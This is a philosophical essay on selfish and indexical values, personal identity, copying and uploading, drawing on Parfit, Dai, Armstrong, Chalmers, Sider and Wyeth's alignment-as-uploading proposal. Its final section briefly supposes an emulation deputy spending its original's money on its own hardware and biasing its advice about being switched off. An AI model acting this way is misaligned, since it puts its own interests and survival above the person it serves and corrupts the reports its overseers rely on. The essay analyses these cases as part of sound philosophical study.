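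A symmetrical version of the problem makes refusing look worse. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if it had landed the other way. Someone who always pays is certain to gain $9,900, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. A selfish agent might still pay if she treats her decision as evidence of what she would have done had the coin landed the other way. That evidence would be weaker if the two cases differed, for example if Omega asked for $200 on tails.

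Counterfactual mugging, however, is also a problem for unselfish agents. Suppose Ana gives all her money to famine relief and doesn't mind whose money relieves the famine, so her values are not indexical. If she updates her beliefs in the ordinary way, she will refuse Omega on tails, because the famine fund would lose $100 and gain nothing. Yet before the toss she would have wanted to be someone who pays, for the sake of the same fund.

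### One unit for me or two for my copy

Dai's other case is a better test of selfish values. Somebody is about to copy Ana, and one of the two copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, if Ana regards both copies as her future, she wants the chooser to pick the two units for the other copy. She would also want this if she expected to be only one of them, with an even chance of being either, because that choice would give her one unit on average and the alternative would give her half a unit.

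After the copying, the chooser and the other copy are different people. If the chooser's self-weight is s, she values keeping the unit at s and giving two away at 2. If s is above 2, she keeps the unit, which Ana had hoped she wouldn't do. If s is below 2, she gives the two units away, and there is no conflict.

A smaller self-weight only makes the conflict rarer. Suppose the other copy would get k units instead of two, and the chooser's self-weight is s. Ana wants the chooser to give the units away whenever k is above 1, but the chooser will refuse whenever k is below s, so they disagree when k is between 1 and s. With a self-weight of 1.2, they would disagree about a gift of 1.1 units. The disagreement disappears only when the self-weight falls to 1. The conflict would not arise if Ana cared only about famine relief and the pleasures were donations, because she would want the larger donation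 both before and after the copying.

The conflict does depend on how Ana thinks of the copies beforehand. Suppose she believes that only the copy with her original body will be her. If she knows that this copy will choose, she wants it to keep the unit, and it will. If she knows that the emulation will choose, she wants it to give the two units away, and a selfish emulation won't. But on her view that is an ordinary disagreement with another person, not a conflict between her earlier and later values.

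### Whether indexical values are reflectively consistent

In 2023, Dai put the problem first on a list of difficulties for updateless decision theory. He wrote that indexical values are not reflectively consistent. The theory avoids the problem only by assuming that agents have no such values, since its utility functions all have the form U(w). But humans seem to have indexical values, and Dai didn't know what they should do about them.

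Put in terms of the copying case, the argument is:

1. An agent with indexical values ranks outcomes according to who she is and what time it is.
2. She can foresee that someone who inherits those values, such as a copy or her own later self, will rank some outcomes differently from the way she ranks them now.
3. If that person has to choose between those outcomes, the choice will sometimes be worse by her present values.
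4. So, by her present values, she would rather give that person different values or a different decision rule.
5. An agent who would want this is not reflectively consistent.

The second step isn't true of every indexical value. Sidgwick's egoist always ranks outcomes the same way if nobody copies her, and an exponential discounter's ranking of future payments is also stable. The argument therefore applies to some indexical values all the time, and to others only in unusual circumstances such as copying.

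One commenter replied to Dai that people may not have thought of the right kind of selfish value yet. The commenter proposed favouring the original, so that anyone unsure whether she is the original or a copy acts in the original's interests. If Omega predicts by simulating people, this value would give Ana a reason to pay, since she might be the simulation, and her payment would then earn the real Ana $10,000. It would also give Ana and her emulation the same goal. But the commenter wasn't sure that the value was still indexical, and it isn't once "the original" refers to Ana no matter who is thinking it. It is also a strange kind of selfishness, since an emulation with this value would let itself be tortured to save Ana from a slightly longer torture.

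Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, compared the problem with hyperbolic discounting, a form of near bias in which impatience grows sharply as a reward gets close. Suppose Ana divides the value of any payment by one plus the number of days until it arrives. She prefers $15 in 12 days to $10 in 10 days, because the first is worth about 1.15 to her now and the second about 0.91. On the tenth day, the $10 is worth 10 to her and the $15 only 5, so she takes the $10. Kosoy described this as a disagreement between copies of Ana at different times. Selfish copies who exist side by side disagree in a similar way. Kosoy granted that both patterns might accurately describe human psychology, but she held that it is always sensible to commit oneself to caring about one's copies, that failing to do so is irrational, and that rational agents should be able to settle such disagreements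 by negotiating internally.

Kosoy seems right about Ana before the copying, when a commitment would benefit both of the people she expects to become. It is less clear why a copy who has made no commitment should start to care about the other one. She stands to lose a unit of pleasure and gain nothing, unless the other copy can repay her. The impatient Ana, by contrast, is compensated for waiting, because the person who waits for the $15 also gets to spend it. Brink made this point about compensation against Parfit.

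In another discussion, Dai also observed that a person probably couldn't make the commitment binding, even if she wanted to, without futuristic technology for changing her own mind. If she succeeded, she would be selfish in a different way, which might seem alien to her now. He thought she could reasonably want to think about it for a long time first.

A further objection in the 2023 thread was that non-indexical values aren't reflectively consistent either if the agent updates on what it learns, as with the Ana who cares only about famine relief. So giving up indexical values would not be enough to make an agent reflectively consistent. She might also have to stop acting on her latest beliefs. That would be a lot to ask of anyone, which suggests that failing this test isn't, by itself, a good reason to abandon a value.

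The argument also depends on judging later preferences by earlier ones. The copy who keeps her unit is doing what she thinks best, and she may see no reason to defer to what Ana wanted the day before. Defenders of future bias made a similar point about the patient who accepts a second pill on Wednesday. But if this copy is about to be copied again, she will be in Ana's position and will want to bind her own successors.

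In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents keep their properties over time. They sketch basic results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory. If Dai is right that this kind of theory can't accommodate indexical values, a selfish agent won't be able to use such results to work out whether she would keep her selfish values.

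### Freezing values or rewinding them

Suppose Ana is a narrowing agent and realizes that her values are unstable. According to Dai, an AI with this design would freeze its current values, because by those values its best option is to turn itself into a description-based agent that permanently cares about whomever it cares about now.

A human might react differently. Dai thought that an AI would judge its decision theory only by that same theory, while people also use something he called "normativity" or "philosophy", which he found mysterious. Ana might decide that it was a mistake to let her observations change her values. She could then rewind her values to an earlier state. If she went back to before her first observation, she would care about everyone and no longer be selfish.

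In the copying case, the result of freezing depends on when she does it.

| What Ana does | Whom she cares about when the choice comes | What the chooser does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lets her concern go on narrowing | Only the chooser | Keeps one unit |
| Freezes it before the copying | Everyone with her experiences up to then, which includes both copies | Gives two units away |
| Freezes it after the copies' experiences differ | Only the chooser | Keeps one unit |
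| Rewinds it to the start | Everyone | Gives two units away |

Freezing before the copying gives Ana what she wants at that time without making her care about strangers. Rewinding requires much more of her, and it leads to altruism only because Dai supposed, as a concrete example, that narrowing agents start by caring about everyone, which babies probably don't do. If Ana's concern began with her own hunger and later spread to her mother and her friends, rewinding would make her more selfish.

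One commenter suggested that a narrowing agent might not want to freeze its values. Its goal could be the welfare of a particular person whose identity it doesn't yet fully know. It would then learn more about who that person is from each observation without changing its values, and freezing would only commit it to its current best guess about who the person is. The commenter admitted that this comes close to the description-based design, with the description filled in gradually.

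Dai also mentioned a third option, which is to value not having a very alien decision theory and so keep the unstable one. He didn't choose among the three. He concluded that selfishness may raise just as many difficult philosophical problems as altruism.

### How concern for copies changes a bet

An agent's attitude to its copies can affect what it should do even when it isn't offered a chance to help or harm them. Armstrong shows this with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Whenever she wakes, she can't tell which day it is.

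Philosophers have long disagreed about whether Beauty should then give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3. Armstrong avoids the dispute by asking what she should do. Each time she wakes, the researchers offer her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and she has to decide the most she should pay for it.

Armstrong counts her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people, since neither remembers the other. They think alike, so they will make the same decision. If the price is x and Beauty is a total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, then tails gives two people a gain of 1 − x each and heads gives one person a loss of x. The expected value of buying is

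½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

which is positive as long as x is below 2/3. If she is an average utilitarian and her selves are the only people who count, the two gains on tails average to a single gain:

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x

She should then pay no more than 1/2. The two Beauties agree about the coin and about how often each will wake, so the difference in price comes entirely from how they combine the welfare of their selves. If the average utilitarian also counts other people, her limit rises to about 65p with ten others and approaches 2/3 as the number grows.

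Armstrong justifies these prices by what Beauty would want on Sunday. She can commit her later selves to a policy, provided they remember the commitment and share her preferences. This argument doesn't work for selves who care only about themselves, because their preferences differ. For them he uses the more contestable principle that agents should decide the same way in two situations if both offer the same possible joint decisions with the same results for each agent. Armstrong notes that causal decision theorists could object to treating the decisions as joint, since neither self's decision causes the other's.

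He also finds that "selfish" has two meanings here, and shows this with a variant in which nobody exists before the coin toss. On heads, a machine creates one person, who is equally likely to be Sleeping Beauty or an otherwise identical Snow White. On tails, it creates both. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about Beauty. A psychologically selfish Beauty also counts Snow White as herself, because their minds are the same, but only when Snow White exists alone.

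| What happens | Probability | Value to a physically selfish Beauty | Value to a psychologically selfish Beauty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price worth paying | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

An earlier version of Armstrong's paper had given selfish agents only the lower price, arguing that they value these outcomes as average utilitarians do. In *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a writer known as Beluga argued for the higher one. Beluga imagined that the machine puts the people it creates into two cells, each already containing a gnome who will adopt the goals of anyone who appears there. A gnome could be in either cell and the coin could land either way, which makes four equally likely cases. Somebody appears in the gnome's cell in three of them,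 and two of those three are tails. A gnome who sees somebody appear should therefore assign tails a probability of 2/3 and advise paying up to that price. Beluga saw no reason why a selfish person shouldn't take the advice.

Armstrong objected that the gnome in the empty cell distorts the problem. He thought the advice would be to pay no more than 1/2 if the coin also determined the number of gnomes, so that every gnome saw somebody appear. Beluga answered that the gnomes are useful only because they exist however the coin lands, which makes the problem an ordinary case of learning from evidence for them.

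Dai also objected to the lower price. Suppose that researchers toss a coin, tell 99 people how it landed and tell a hundredth person the opposite. If Ana hears "heads", she should surely pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 on heads. But suppose that being selfish means averaging over all the people she could be, given what she has heard. If the ticket costs x dollars, the 99 people who heard "heads" gain an average of 1 − x on heads, and the one person who heard it loses x on tails. Ana should then pay at most 50 cents, as if she had heard nothing. Armstrong replied that the calculation should include how much likelier people are to hear "heads" when the coin has landed heads. A physically selfish Ana would pay up to 99 cents without this correction, because she has a 99% chance of hearing the truth.

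The higher price also has an awkward consequence. In an example by Nick Bostrom, physicists can't tell whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A selfish philosopher who reasoned like the gnome would bet on the larger universe at enormous odds, without any astronomical evidence, merely because it has more people. Beluga acknowledged this but didn't think it a strong objection. On Armstrong's account, such a bet makes sense for a total utilitarian who has a trillion trillion copies in the larger universe, since all the copies would win together. A philosopher who is selfish in the psychological sense should bet at even odds, because he will collect only one prize however many copies he has.

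Even a psychologically selfish agent may change the price she is willing to pay for a bet when she learns where she is. Suppose the machine creates one person on heads, in Room 1, and two people on tails, one in Room 1 and one in Room 2. Whoever is in Room 1 is offered a ticket worth $1 on heads, at price x. Before Ana knows her room, she reckons that on tails there is an even chance that the other person will have to pay, so a policy of buying is worth ½(1 − x) − ½(x/2) to her, which is positive if x is below 2/3. Once she learns that she is in Room 1, the whole loss on tails would be hers, so she will pay only up to 1/2. Armstrong, who worked through this example in reply to Dai, said that selfish agents have problems with commitments, because telling them where they are changes what they want as well as what they know.

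Armstrong concluded that selfishness is not a stable concept, and that agents who could change their definition of it would have a motive to do so. He thinks an agent's preferences should determine whom it is useful for that agent to count as itself, so agents with different preferences may reach different answers. Philosophers usually work in the opposite order, deciding first which future people count as oneself and then what a selfish person would want.

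## Whether a copy of a person counts as that person

When Ana wants to finish her proof, she wants a future person, herself, to finish it. Normally it is obvious who that person is. But if engineers copy her tonight, two people will wake up tomorrow with her memories, and whether she gets what she wanted may depend on which of them, if either, is Ana.

A separate question is whether Ana should care about the copy's future as she cares about her own. Most people assume this depends on whether the copy is her, but Parfit thought she may have just as much reason to care about it even if it isn't.

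### Parfit's teletransporter

Parfit imagined travelling to Mars by teletransporter. A machine on Earth destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell, and a machine on Mars uses the record to build an identical brain and body from new matter. The man who wakes up on Mars remembers pressing the button and has the same shaving cut on his lip. Some people regard this as a fast way to travel, while others think Parfit has died and the man on Mars is only a replica.

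Later in the story, a new scanner records Parfit but leaves him alive. He walks out of the cubicle on Earth and learns that the scanner has damaged his heart, so he will die within days. His healthy replica on Mars tries to console him over an intercom. The replica loves Parfit's wife, will look after the children with her, and will finish the book Parfit is writing. Parfit admits that the replica can finish it as well as he could, but this consoles him only a little. He calls this the Branch-Line Case because he is on a branch of his life that will soon end, while the main line continues on Mars.

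In this case, it is hard to believe that the replica is Parfit, because it feels nothing when he pinches himself and will live for forty years after he dies. Parfit argued that his prospects are still about as good as ordinary survival, even though they seem almost as bad as ordinary death if the replica is not him. Parfit (1987) had trouble believing his own conclusion, and conceded that it would be far easier to believe that what matters is that soon nobody alive will be him. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he also admitted that he would not look forward to his replica's life.

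### The argument from division

In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit defends his position with a case taken from the philosopher David Wiggins. Parfit imagines that he is one of three identical triplets, and that an accident has fatally injured his body and his brothers' brains. Surgeons divide his brain and put one half into each brother's body. Two men wake up, and each remembers Parfit's life and believes he is Parfit.

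People have survived strokes that disabled half of their brain, and Parfit supposed that either half of his could manage alone. He doubted that surgeons would ever be able to divide the lower part of the brain without harming it, but he thought that the strangest part of the story, one consciousness becoming two, had already happened. Surgeons had treated severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that connect the brain's hemispheres. In tests afterwards, each hemisphere could answer questions with the hand it controlled, apparently unaware of what the other saw.

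His argument, in outline, is:

1. If the surgeons transplanted one half of my brain and destroyed the other, I would survive.
2. If they transplant both halves, I am related to each of the two men exactly as I would have been to the one survivor.
3. I can't be both men, because they are two different people, and nothing could make me one of them instead of the other. So I am neither.
4. But my relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, so division is not as bad as death.
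5. So identity is not what matters in survival.

Someone might resist the third step by saying that the two men together are Parfit. Parfit replied that the two men could live at opposite ends of the Earth, forget what each other looked like, and one day play tennis as strangers. He thought it would be absurd to say that one person was playing against himself without knowing it.

To support the fourth step, Parfit compared a person who dreads division with someone who hears of a drug that would double his remaining years and thinks that taking it would kill him. Division also doubles the person's remaining years, although the extra years run side by side. Parfit also imagined a community in which children suffer psychological harm unless they have a twin. If some mothers began to have triplets, it would be silly to grieve that these children had no twin, because they needed at least one sibling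 and have two.

Ana's ambition to finish the proof herself is indexical, so if neither of the women who wake up is Ana, it seems that neither can fulfil it. Parfit considered this complaint from a would-be novelist. He answered that it makes sense only if people have souls, or something similar, that could go with one half of the brain and not the other. Otherwise "I shall be one of them" and "I shall be neither" describe the same events. Similarly, when the French Socialist Party split in 1881, people could have argued about whether it still existed without disagreeing about anything that had happened. Parfit thought "neither of them is me" was the best description of his division, but he denied that an ambition could succeed or fail because of a choice of description.

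Ana's value would still be indexical if she took Parfit's advice. She would want somebody with the right connections to her, as she is now, to finish the proof. If the mark moved from Ana to Ben, the same wish would be for a proof by somebody connected to Ben. But now two later people could each satisfy it. A person who longs to be both a novelist and a philosopher could benefit from this by dividing and having both careers. Parfit noticed, though, that if he most wanted to write a particular book, both men would wake up wanting to write it, and there would be no point in both doing so.

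### Attempts to keep identity and concern together

Lewis agreed that division isn't like death, but he wanted to keep the ordinary belief that identity is what matters. Sider (2018) explains in *Asymmetric personal identity* that Lewis's solution was to say there were two people all along. Before the operation they shared a body and a mind, rather as a statue and its bronze share a place. Lewis could say this because he took a person to be a series of momentary stages, and two series can have their early stages in common. Both people therefore survive when the surgeons divide the brain.

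On this view, it is unclear whom Ana means when she says "I" before the operation, because two people share her body and both are speaking. Lewis held that what she says is true if it is true of both people, false if it is false of both, and neither true nor false otherwise. Sider prefers the view that a person is a single stage, and that "I will finish the proof" is true if a later stage with the right connections to the speaker finishes it.

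Nozick proposed that a person survives as whoever most closely continues her, if the connection is close enough. If she divides into two people who continue her equally closely, neither is the closest, so on his view she does not survive.

Suppose Ana divides into two women, and one finishes the proof while the other gives up. The views differ on what Ana could truly have said beforehand.

| View | "I will finish the proof" | "I will give up" |
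| --- | --- | --- |
| Parfit | False | False |
| Lewis | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
| Sider | True | True |
| Nozick | False | False |

All four could agree about everything the surgeons and the two women do. If Ana's wish to finish the proof is a wish for the first sentence to be true, she needs a theory of identity to know whether she got what she wanted. This gives some support to Parfit's suspicion that she should not have wished for that.

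Nozick's theory fits ordinary reactions better when one candidate is clearly the closest continuer. Chalmers (2014) notes in *Mind Uploading* that, on such a theory, whether the copy is the same person depends on whether the original survives. Ana's closest continuer is the emulation if the scan destroys her brain, but the woman with that brain if it survives. Likewise, Parfit arrives on Mars in the first half of his story and stays on Earth in the second.

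The trouble with Nozick's theory is that it makes a person's survival depend on what happens to somebody else. Parfit imagined that surgeons divide his brain and successfully transplant the first half into his brother Jack. Under Nozick's theory, Parfit wakes up in Jack's body if someone drops the other half on a concrete floor, but he no longer exists if the second transplant also succeeds, because the two recipients tie as his closest continuer. A patient who accepted the theory and thought that identity was what mattered would therefore have to hope that the second transplant failed.

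Bernard Williams had objected that theories of this kind violate two requirements: whether a later person is me must depend only on how he and I are related, and something so important can't depend on a trivial fact. He concluded that a replica would not be the original even if it was the only one. Parfit accepted both requirements but applied them to what matters instead of to identity. His relation to the man in Jack's body is equally good whatever happens in the other wing, although the other transplant affects whether to call that relation "identity".

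### Whether fear follows the body

Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, described one experiment in two ways. In the first, scientists will exchange the minds of A and B, so that the person in B's body has A's memories and character, and the reverse. Afterwards they will give one of the two people $100,000 and torture the other. deRosset (2025) sets out the argument that seems to follow:

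1. It is rational for A to hope that the person in B's body gets the money, and not the torture, only if A will be that person.
2. It is rational for A to hope for this.
3. So A will be the person in B's body.

This suggests that people continue to exist wherever their memories and character do, and so could survive as emulations. But the first premise rests on the assumption that self-concern has to follow identity. Parfit could accept the second premise, reject the first, and leave open which person is identical to which.

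In the second description, someone who has me in his power says that he will torture me tomorrow. In a passage quoted in the course notes *Williams on expectations and the self*, he adds that by then I will have forgotten his announcement, which would do little to reassure me. *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023), the notes for another course, describes further steps, in which the captor says that he will erase more of my memories, then give me the memories and character of a fictional person, and finally give me those of a real one. Williams thought that I should be frightened at every step. But the last step is also what happens to A's body in the first description, where the person being tortured seemed to be someone else.

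Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the self and the future*, examines Williams's claim that imagining a case from the inside favours the view that people go with their bodies, while imagining it from the outside favours the view that they go with their minds. If so, how afraid we expect to be of a future pain is not a reliable guide to who will feel it.

Parfit objected to Williams's argument from small steps. He imagined a range of cases, the Combined Spectrum, in which surgeons replace more and more of his cells with cells like Greta Garbo's. In the first case they replace none. In the second they replace a few, so he wakes up with some apparent memories of her life and a new enjoyment of acting. In the last they destroy his whole brain and body and build a replica of Garbo. If no small step could make him somebody else, that replica would be Parfit, which is implausible. So either replacing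 one more cell would at some point make him somebody else, though no experiment could find that point, or in some of the middle cases the question "Will that be me?" has no answer. Parfit thought the second much easier to believe.

Williams's prisoner faces the same choice and wants a yes or no answer. Fear does not seem to allow for a person who is partly oneself. That may explain why Parfit could accept his own argument and still not look forward to his replica's life.

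### Whether ordinary self-concern needs a defence

Parfit also had an argument that doesn't involve anyone dividing. He held that the fact that Ana will be the same person tomorrow just consists in other facts, about her body and the connections between her thoughts. If one fact just consists in others, he argued, only those others can matter. His example was a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart is still beating. If the heartbeat does no good in itself, then being able to call the patient alive because of it does no good either.

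The philosopher Mark Johnston reversed this argument in *Human Concerns Without Superlative Selves*. As Parfit reports his reply, the higher-level fact may be the one that matters, and the lower-level facts then matter because they add up to it. Ana may reasonably care about being alive next year, and therefore about whatever her being alive consists in. Johnston added that if everything consists in the movements of particles, and no such movement matters in itself, Parfit's principle implies that nothing matters.

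Parfit answered that he had a closer relation in mind. Someone who knew all about Ana's body and thoughts, and who understood the word "person", could work out whether she was still the same person, but understanding English wouldn't let anyone work out what Ana is like from the movements of her particles. This seems to answer the charge that nothing would matter, but it doesn't show that Johnston was wrong about Ana. Two signatures in a register have no importance in themselves, but they matter a great deal to a couple because signing makes them married. Parfit could say that marriage changes how people go on to behave, whereas calling a replica "Parfit" changes nothing. In everyday life, though, identity and the connections Parfit valued always come together, so Ana has no practical need to decide which she cares about until someone offers to copy her.

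### Regret and anticipation

Philosophers often use people's attitudes to test for personal identity. For example, a person can regret an action in the way people regret what they did themselves only if she was the one who did it. Philosophers also ask whose future pains she has reason to fear and whose future experiences she can anticipate.

Sider argues that whether someone is the same person can depend on whether we look backward or forward in time. He imagines a man called Mitty who leads a dull suburban life and daydreams about fighting crime. Every night he gets up and actually fights crime. At night he remembers his days, but by day he remembers none of his nights. Nighttime Mitty can regret what Daytime Mitty did, so he can truly say that he was in the suburbs that afternoon. But if Daytime Mitty learned about his nights, Sider thinks, he would envy the crime fighter as a lucky stranger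 who was using his body. On this view, Nighttime Mitty was Daytime Mitty, but Daytime Mitty will not be Nighttime Mitty.

Sider thinks that identity is asymmetric in this way only in extreme cases, but Ana's emulation might be a similar case. It would remember her mistakes and probably regret them as its own. Ana will never remember anything the emulation does, and if she gets up from the scanner in her own body, she may find it hard to think of the emulation's future as hers.

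The philosopher David Velleman argued that nobody can properly anticipate life after dividing into two people. Anticipating an experience means thinking of it as one's own without having to choose whose it is, and after dividing there are two people to choose between. Sider doubts this. He imagines people who regularly enter a chamber, fall asleep and divide, one waking in a red room and the other in a blue one. After ten rounds, one woman would have become 1,024 people. One of them would remember only red rooms, but about two thirds would remember between four and six red rooms. Sider expects that someone with such a history would look forward to waking up and would think the chance of a red room was 50%.

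This is puzzling, because she already knows everything that will happen. It is also awkward for Sider. On his account she can truly say that she will wake in a red room and also truly say that she will wake in a blue one, so it seems that she should be certain of each. He suggests that wondering what will happen to oneself is a distinct kind of indexical thought, which doesn't reduce to knowing who one is and what will happen to that person. If he is right, Ana's hopes for her own future may have an indexical element that "I" and "now" don't fully capture.

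### Three ways of uploading

Unlike Parfit's replica, an emulation has no flesh-and-blood brain. Chalmers discusses three ways engineers might make an emulation. In destructive uploading, they freeze a brain, slice it, record every layer and load the result into a computer. In gradual uploading, tiny devices each learn to do what a single neuron does and then replace it, one neuron at a time. In nondestructive uploading, a scanner records the living brain in enough detail to emulate it, without harming it, though no existing scanner comes close to doing this.

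Chalmers first asks whether an emulation would be conscious. He supposes that engineers replace Ana's neurons one by one with parts that do exactly the same job. She behaves as she would have otherwise and still insists that she is conscious. If her consciousness disappeared along the way, it would have to either vanish when one tiny part was replaced or fade without her noticing. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe, so he concludes that it would last to the end. The argument works only if a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does. Someone who thinks consciousness is essentially biological will also see nothing odd in it fading unnoticed.

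A conscious emulation of a person might still be somebody else. An identical twin whose brain matched Ana's molecule for molecule would have the same kind of experiences, but the twin's survival would not save Ana if someone killed her.

Nondestructive uploading seems the least likely to preserve identity. The woman with Ana's body will naturally think that she is Ana, and that Ana's money and friends are hers and not the emulation's. An optimist can reply that this is a kind of division in which Ana survives as both. Chalmers observes that it is then hard to explain why only one of them should keep the money.

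He uses this case to build an argument against surviving destructive uploading:

1. In nondestructive uploading, the emulation is not Ana.
2. If it is not Ana then, it is not Ana in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, the emulation is not Ana.

Someone who accepts Nozick's theory will reject the second premise, and an optimist who treats copying as division will reject the first.

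Gradual uploading looks much safer. Suppose the engineers replace 1% of Ana's brain every month. It is hard to believe that she could die in any particular month, and if she is the same person from each month to the next, she is still Ana after 100 months. An opponent can answer that small losses add up, so she survives a little less each month. But brains replace their matter all the time, so by the same reasoning everyone would already be slowly dying.

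The engineers could speed up Ana's gradual uploading from years to hours, and then to seconds. It is hard to see why she would survive a very fast replacement but not an instant one, so if she can survive gradual uploading, she can arguably survive destructive uploading too. Chalmers says a pessimist's best answer is that the stages in between are essential. A ship remains the same ship if its owners replace its planks one by one, but a ship built from scratch to the same plan is a new one.

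Parfit discussed a similar case, in which surgeons need to replace every cell of his brain with a healthy duplicate. They can do it in a hundred operations, each replacing a hundredth of the brain, or they can remove all the old cells before inserting any new ones. On the view that he must keep the same brain to survive, he survives the first procedure and dies in the second. Yet both procedures leave the patient with the same new cells in the same places, and Parfit couldn't believe that the order of removing and inserting was worth caring about. So even if the pessimist is right that an instant upload isn't Ana, that may not give her a reason to pay extra for the slow method.

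Chalmers leans towards thinking that he would survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate to try it. He would gladly accept gradual uploading if the alternative was an increasingly slow biological brain. He also predicts that once people have friends who have gone through gradual uploading and say that they feel the same, hardly anyone will doubt that people survive it. He may be right about what people would believe, but the friends' testimony would be weak evidence because, as Parfit pointed out, a mere replica would be just as sure that he was the original.

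### What people think about copies

Chalmers reports a 2009 survey that asked 931 professional philosophers whether teletransportation with new matter was survival or death, and what view they held of personal identity. In the table, a "further fact" means something beyond the physical and mental connections between a person at different times. Each share includes people who only leaned towards the answer, and the rest were unsure or gave some other answer.

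| View of identity | Share of all respondents | Said "survival" | Said "death" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Further fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |
| All respondents | | 38% | 31% |

Philosophers were almost evenly divided, and their theories only partly predicted their answers. More than a fifth of those who favoured a psychological view still thought the traveller dies, perhaps because they required memories and character to have their normal cause in a continuing brain. The survey had no question about uploading, where doubts about whether computers can be conscious would have added to the disagreement. It also had no separate question about concern, so someone who agreed with Parfit that the traveller may not be the same person, but has lost nothing important, would have found neither "survival" nor "death" quite right.

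Some people deny that they have any reason to care about a copy of themselves. In the forum post *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat self*, Usul grants that a copy would be conscious and exactly like him at first. But he thinks his consciousness belongs to the particular matter in his head, so the copy's would be a different one. If he backed up his mind before rafting on lava and then fell in, the backup would comfort him only as life insurance does, because it would look after his family.

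A commenter tested this with a story about aliens who secretly destroy everyone's body each night and replace it with an accurate copy. They offer to leave Usul alone for a month, after which they will destroy him and make no more copies. If he doesn't care about copies, living for a month is much better than living for a day. Usul replied that after a night of worrying he would very likely accept. His answer was consistent, but most people would probably refuse to give up all the years after that month, even if they had agreed with him about the lava.

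Another commenter thought of copies as family, since people tend to care more about those who are more like them and an upload would be far more similar than a brother or sister. This commenter was drawn to the theory that only memory connects a person to her future, which seemed to imply a 50% chance of waking up inside the computer after a scan. Yet the commenter fully expected to get up from the couch in the original body. On this view, a person could care very strongly about a copy, but as a relative rather than as herself.

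The two questions allow four positions. None of these writers defends the view that a copy would be Ana but she could reasonably be indifferent to it. Proximus might hold that view about a copy of himself that would stay off for fifty years, since he cares so little about his own distant future.

| | Ana should care about the copy as about herself | Ana need not care about it in that way |
| --- | --- | --- |
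| **The copy is Ana** | Chalmers leans this way about destructive uploading. Lewis's view of division is similar, since nobody is lost | No defender |
| **The copy is not Ana** | Parfit | Usul |

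## Whether an emulation can stand in for the original

Whether the emulation is Ana affects what she should hope for before the scan, but it doesn't settle how the emulation will behave. Ana may want it to look after her interests, because it thinks faster than she does or because she won't be around. Whether it does so depends on what it wants, and its wishes about "me" will be about itself.

### Successor, deputy and adviser

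An emulation could stand in for Ana as a successor, a deputy or an adviser. A successor lives on in her place after her death. A deputy acts for her while she is alive, for example by managing her money. An adviser only tells people what Ana would want and has no power to act.

If Ana has died, her emulation doesn't have to compete with her, so it can pursue its own proof, friendships and survival much as she would have pursued hers. This gives Ana what she wanted if she wanted somebody with her memories and ambitions to finish the proof. But if she wanted to finish it herself, either the emulation has to be her, or Parfit has to be right that whether it is her shouldn't matter.

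An emulation acting as Ana's deputy may have to choose between her welfare and its own. Suppose it can spend her savings on a medical treatment worth 20 units of welfare to her or on better hardware worth 15 units to itself. If it has inherited a self-weight of 2, it counts its own welfare double, so it scores the hardware at 30 and the treatment at 20, and buys the hardware. Ana has the same self-weight, but she scores the treatment at 40 and the hardware at 15. With a self-weight of 1.2, the emulation would score the hardware at 18 and pay for the treatment.

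To advise on Ana's wishes, the emulation has to know them but doesn't have to share them. It can report that she wants to survive, as her sister could, even if it doesn't care whether she does. But it might bias its answers when it has something at stake, for example if a court asks whether Ana would want it switched off. Its inside knowledge of her also ends at the scan, so it can't tell from memory whether she is now in pain or has grown tired of the proof.

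### Wyeth's four claims

Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, is mainly interested in AIs that act as a person's deputy. His *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, posted in September 2025, is about how to make an AI aligned with a particular person, by which he means that it wants what she wants, even if it is much more capable than she is. He proposes that it should be an emulation of her, or a program that gradually becomes one by studying her. The proposal rests on four claims, two about whether an emulation would be good enough and two about whether anything else would.

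| Claim | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| Weak upload sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original |
| Strong upload sufficiency | An emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, and can even act purely on the wishes she had before the scan |
| Weak upload necessity | In practice, it is very hard to build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person unless an emulation of her is at its core |
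| Strong upload necessity | Nothing except an emulation of a person could be a perfectly aligned successor to her |

Wyeth is confident of weak sufficiency. If an emulation came to control everything, he expects it would guard its original carefully and try to improve her life. He thinks strong sufficiency is roughly true of some people and not of others, because "no law of nature forces you to cooperate with your emulation". In his view, whether an emulation is good enough for someone depends a lot on how indexical her values are. He finds strong necessity reasonably plausible and thinks there is a decent chance it holds for nearly everyone.

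Wyeth's case for necessity also involves indexicality. Replying to a question from Wei Dai, he suggested that a person's values may be about as complex as her whole mind, so that the only way to work them out exactly is to run the mind. Self-reference adds to the difficulty. A programmer could state the goal of reducing suffering without mentioning anyone in particular, but a program that served Ana's wish to prove more theorems would have to identify Ana and what counts as her proving something. Wyeth granted that a pointer to a person is probably much simpler than a model of her. But he thought the pointer would be very hard to construct, whereas he could see how a program might learn the model by imitating her.

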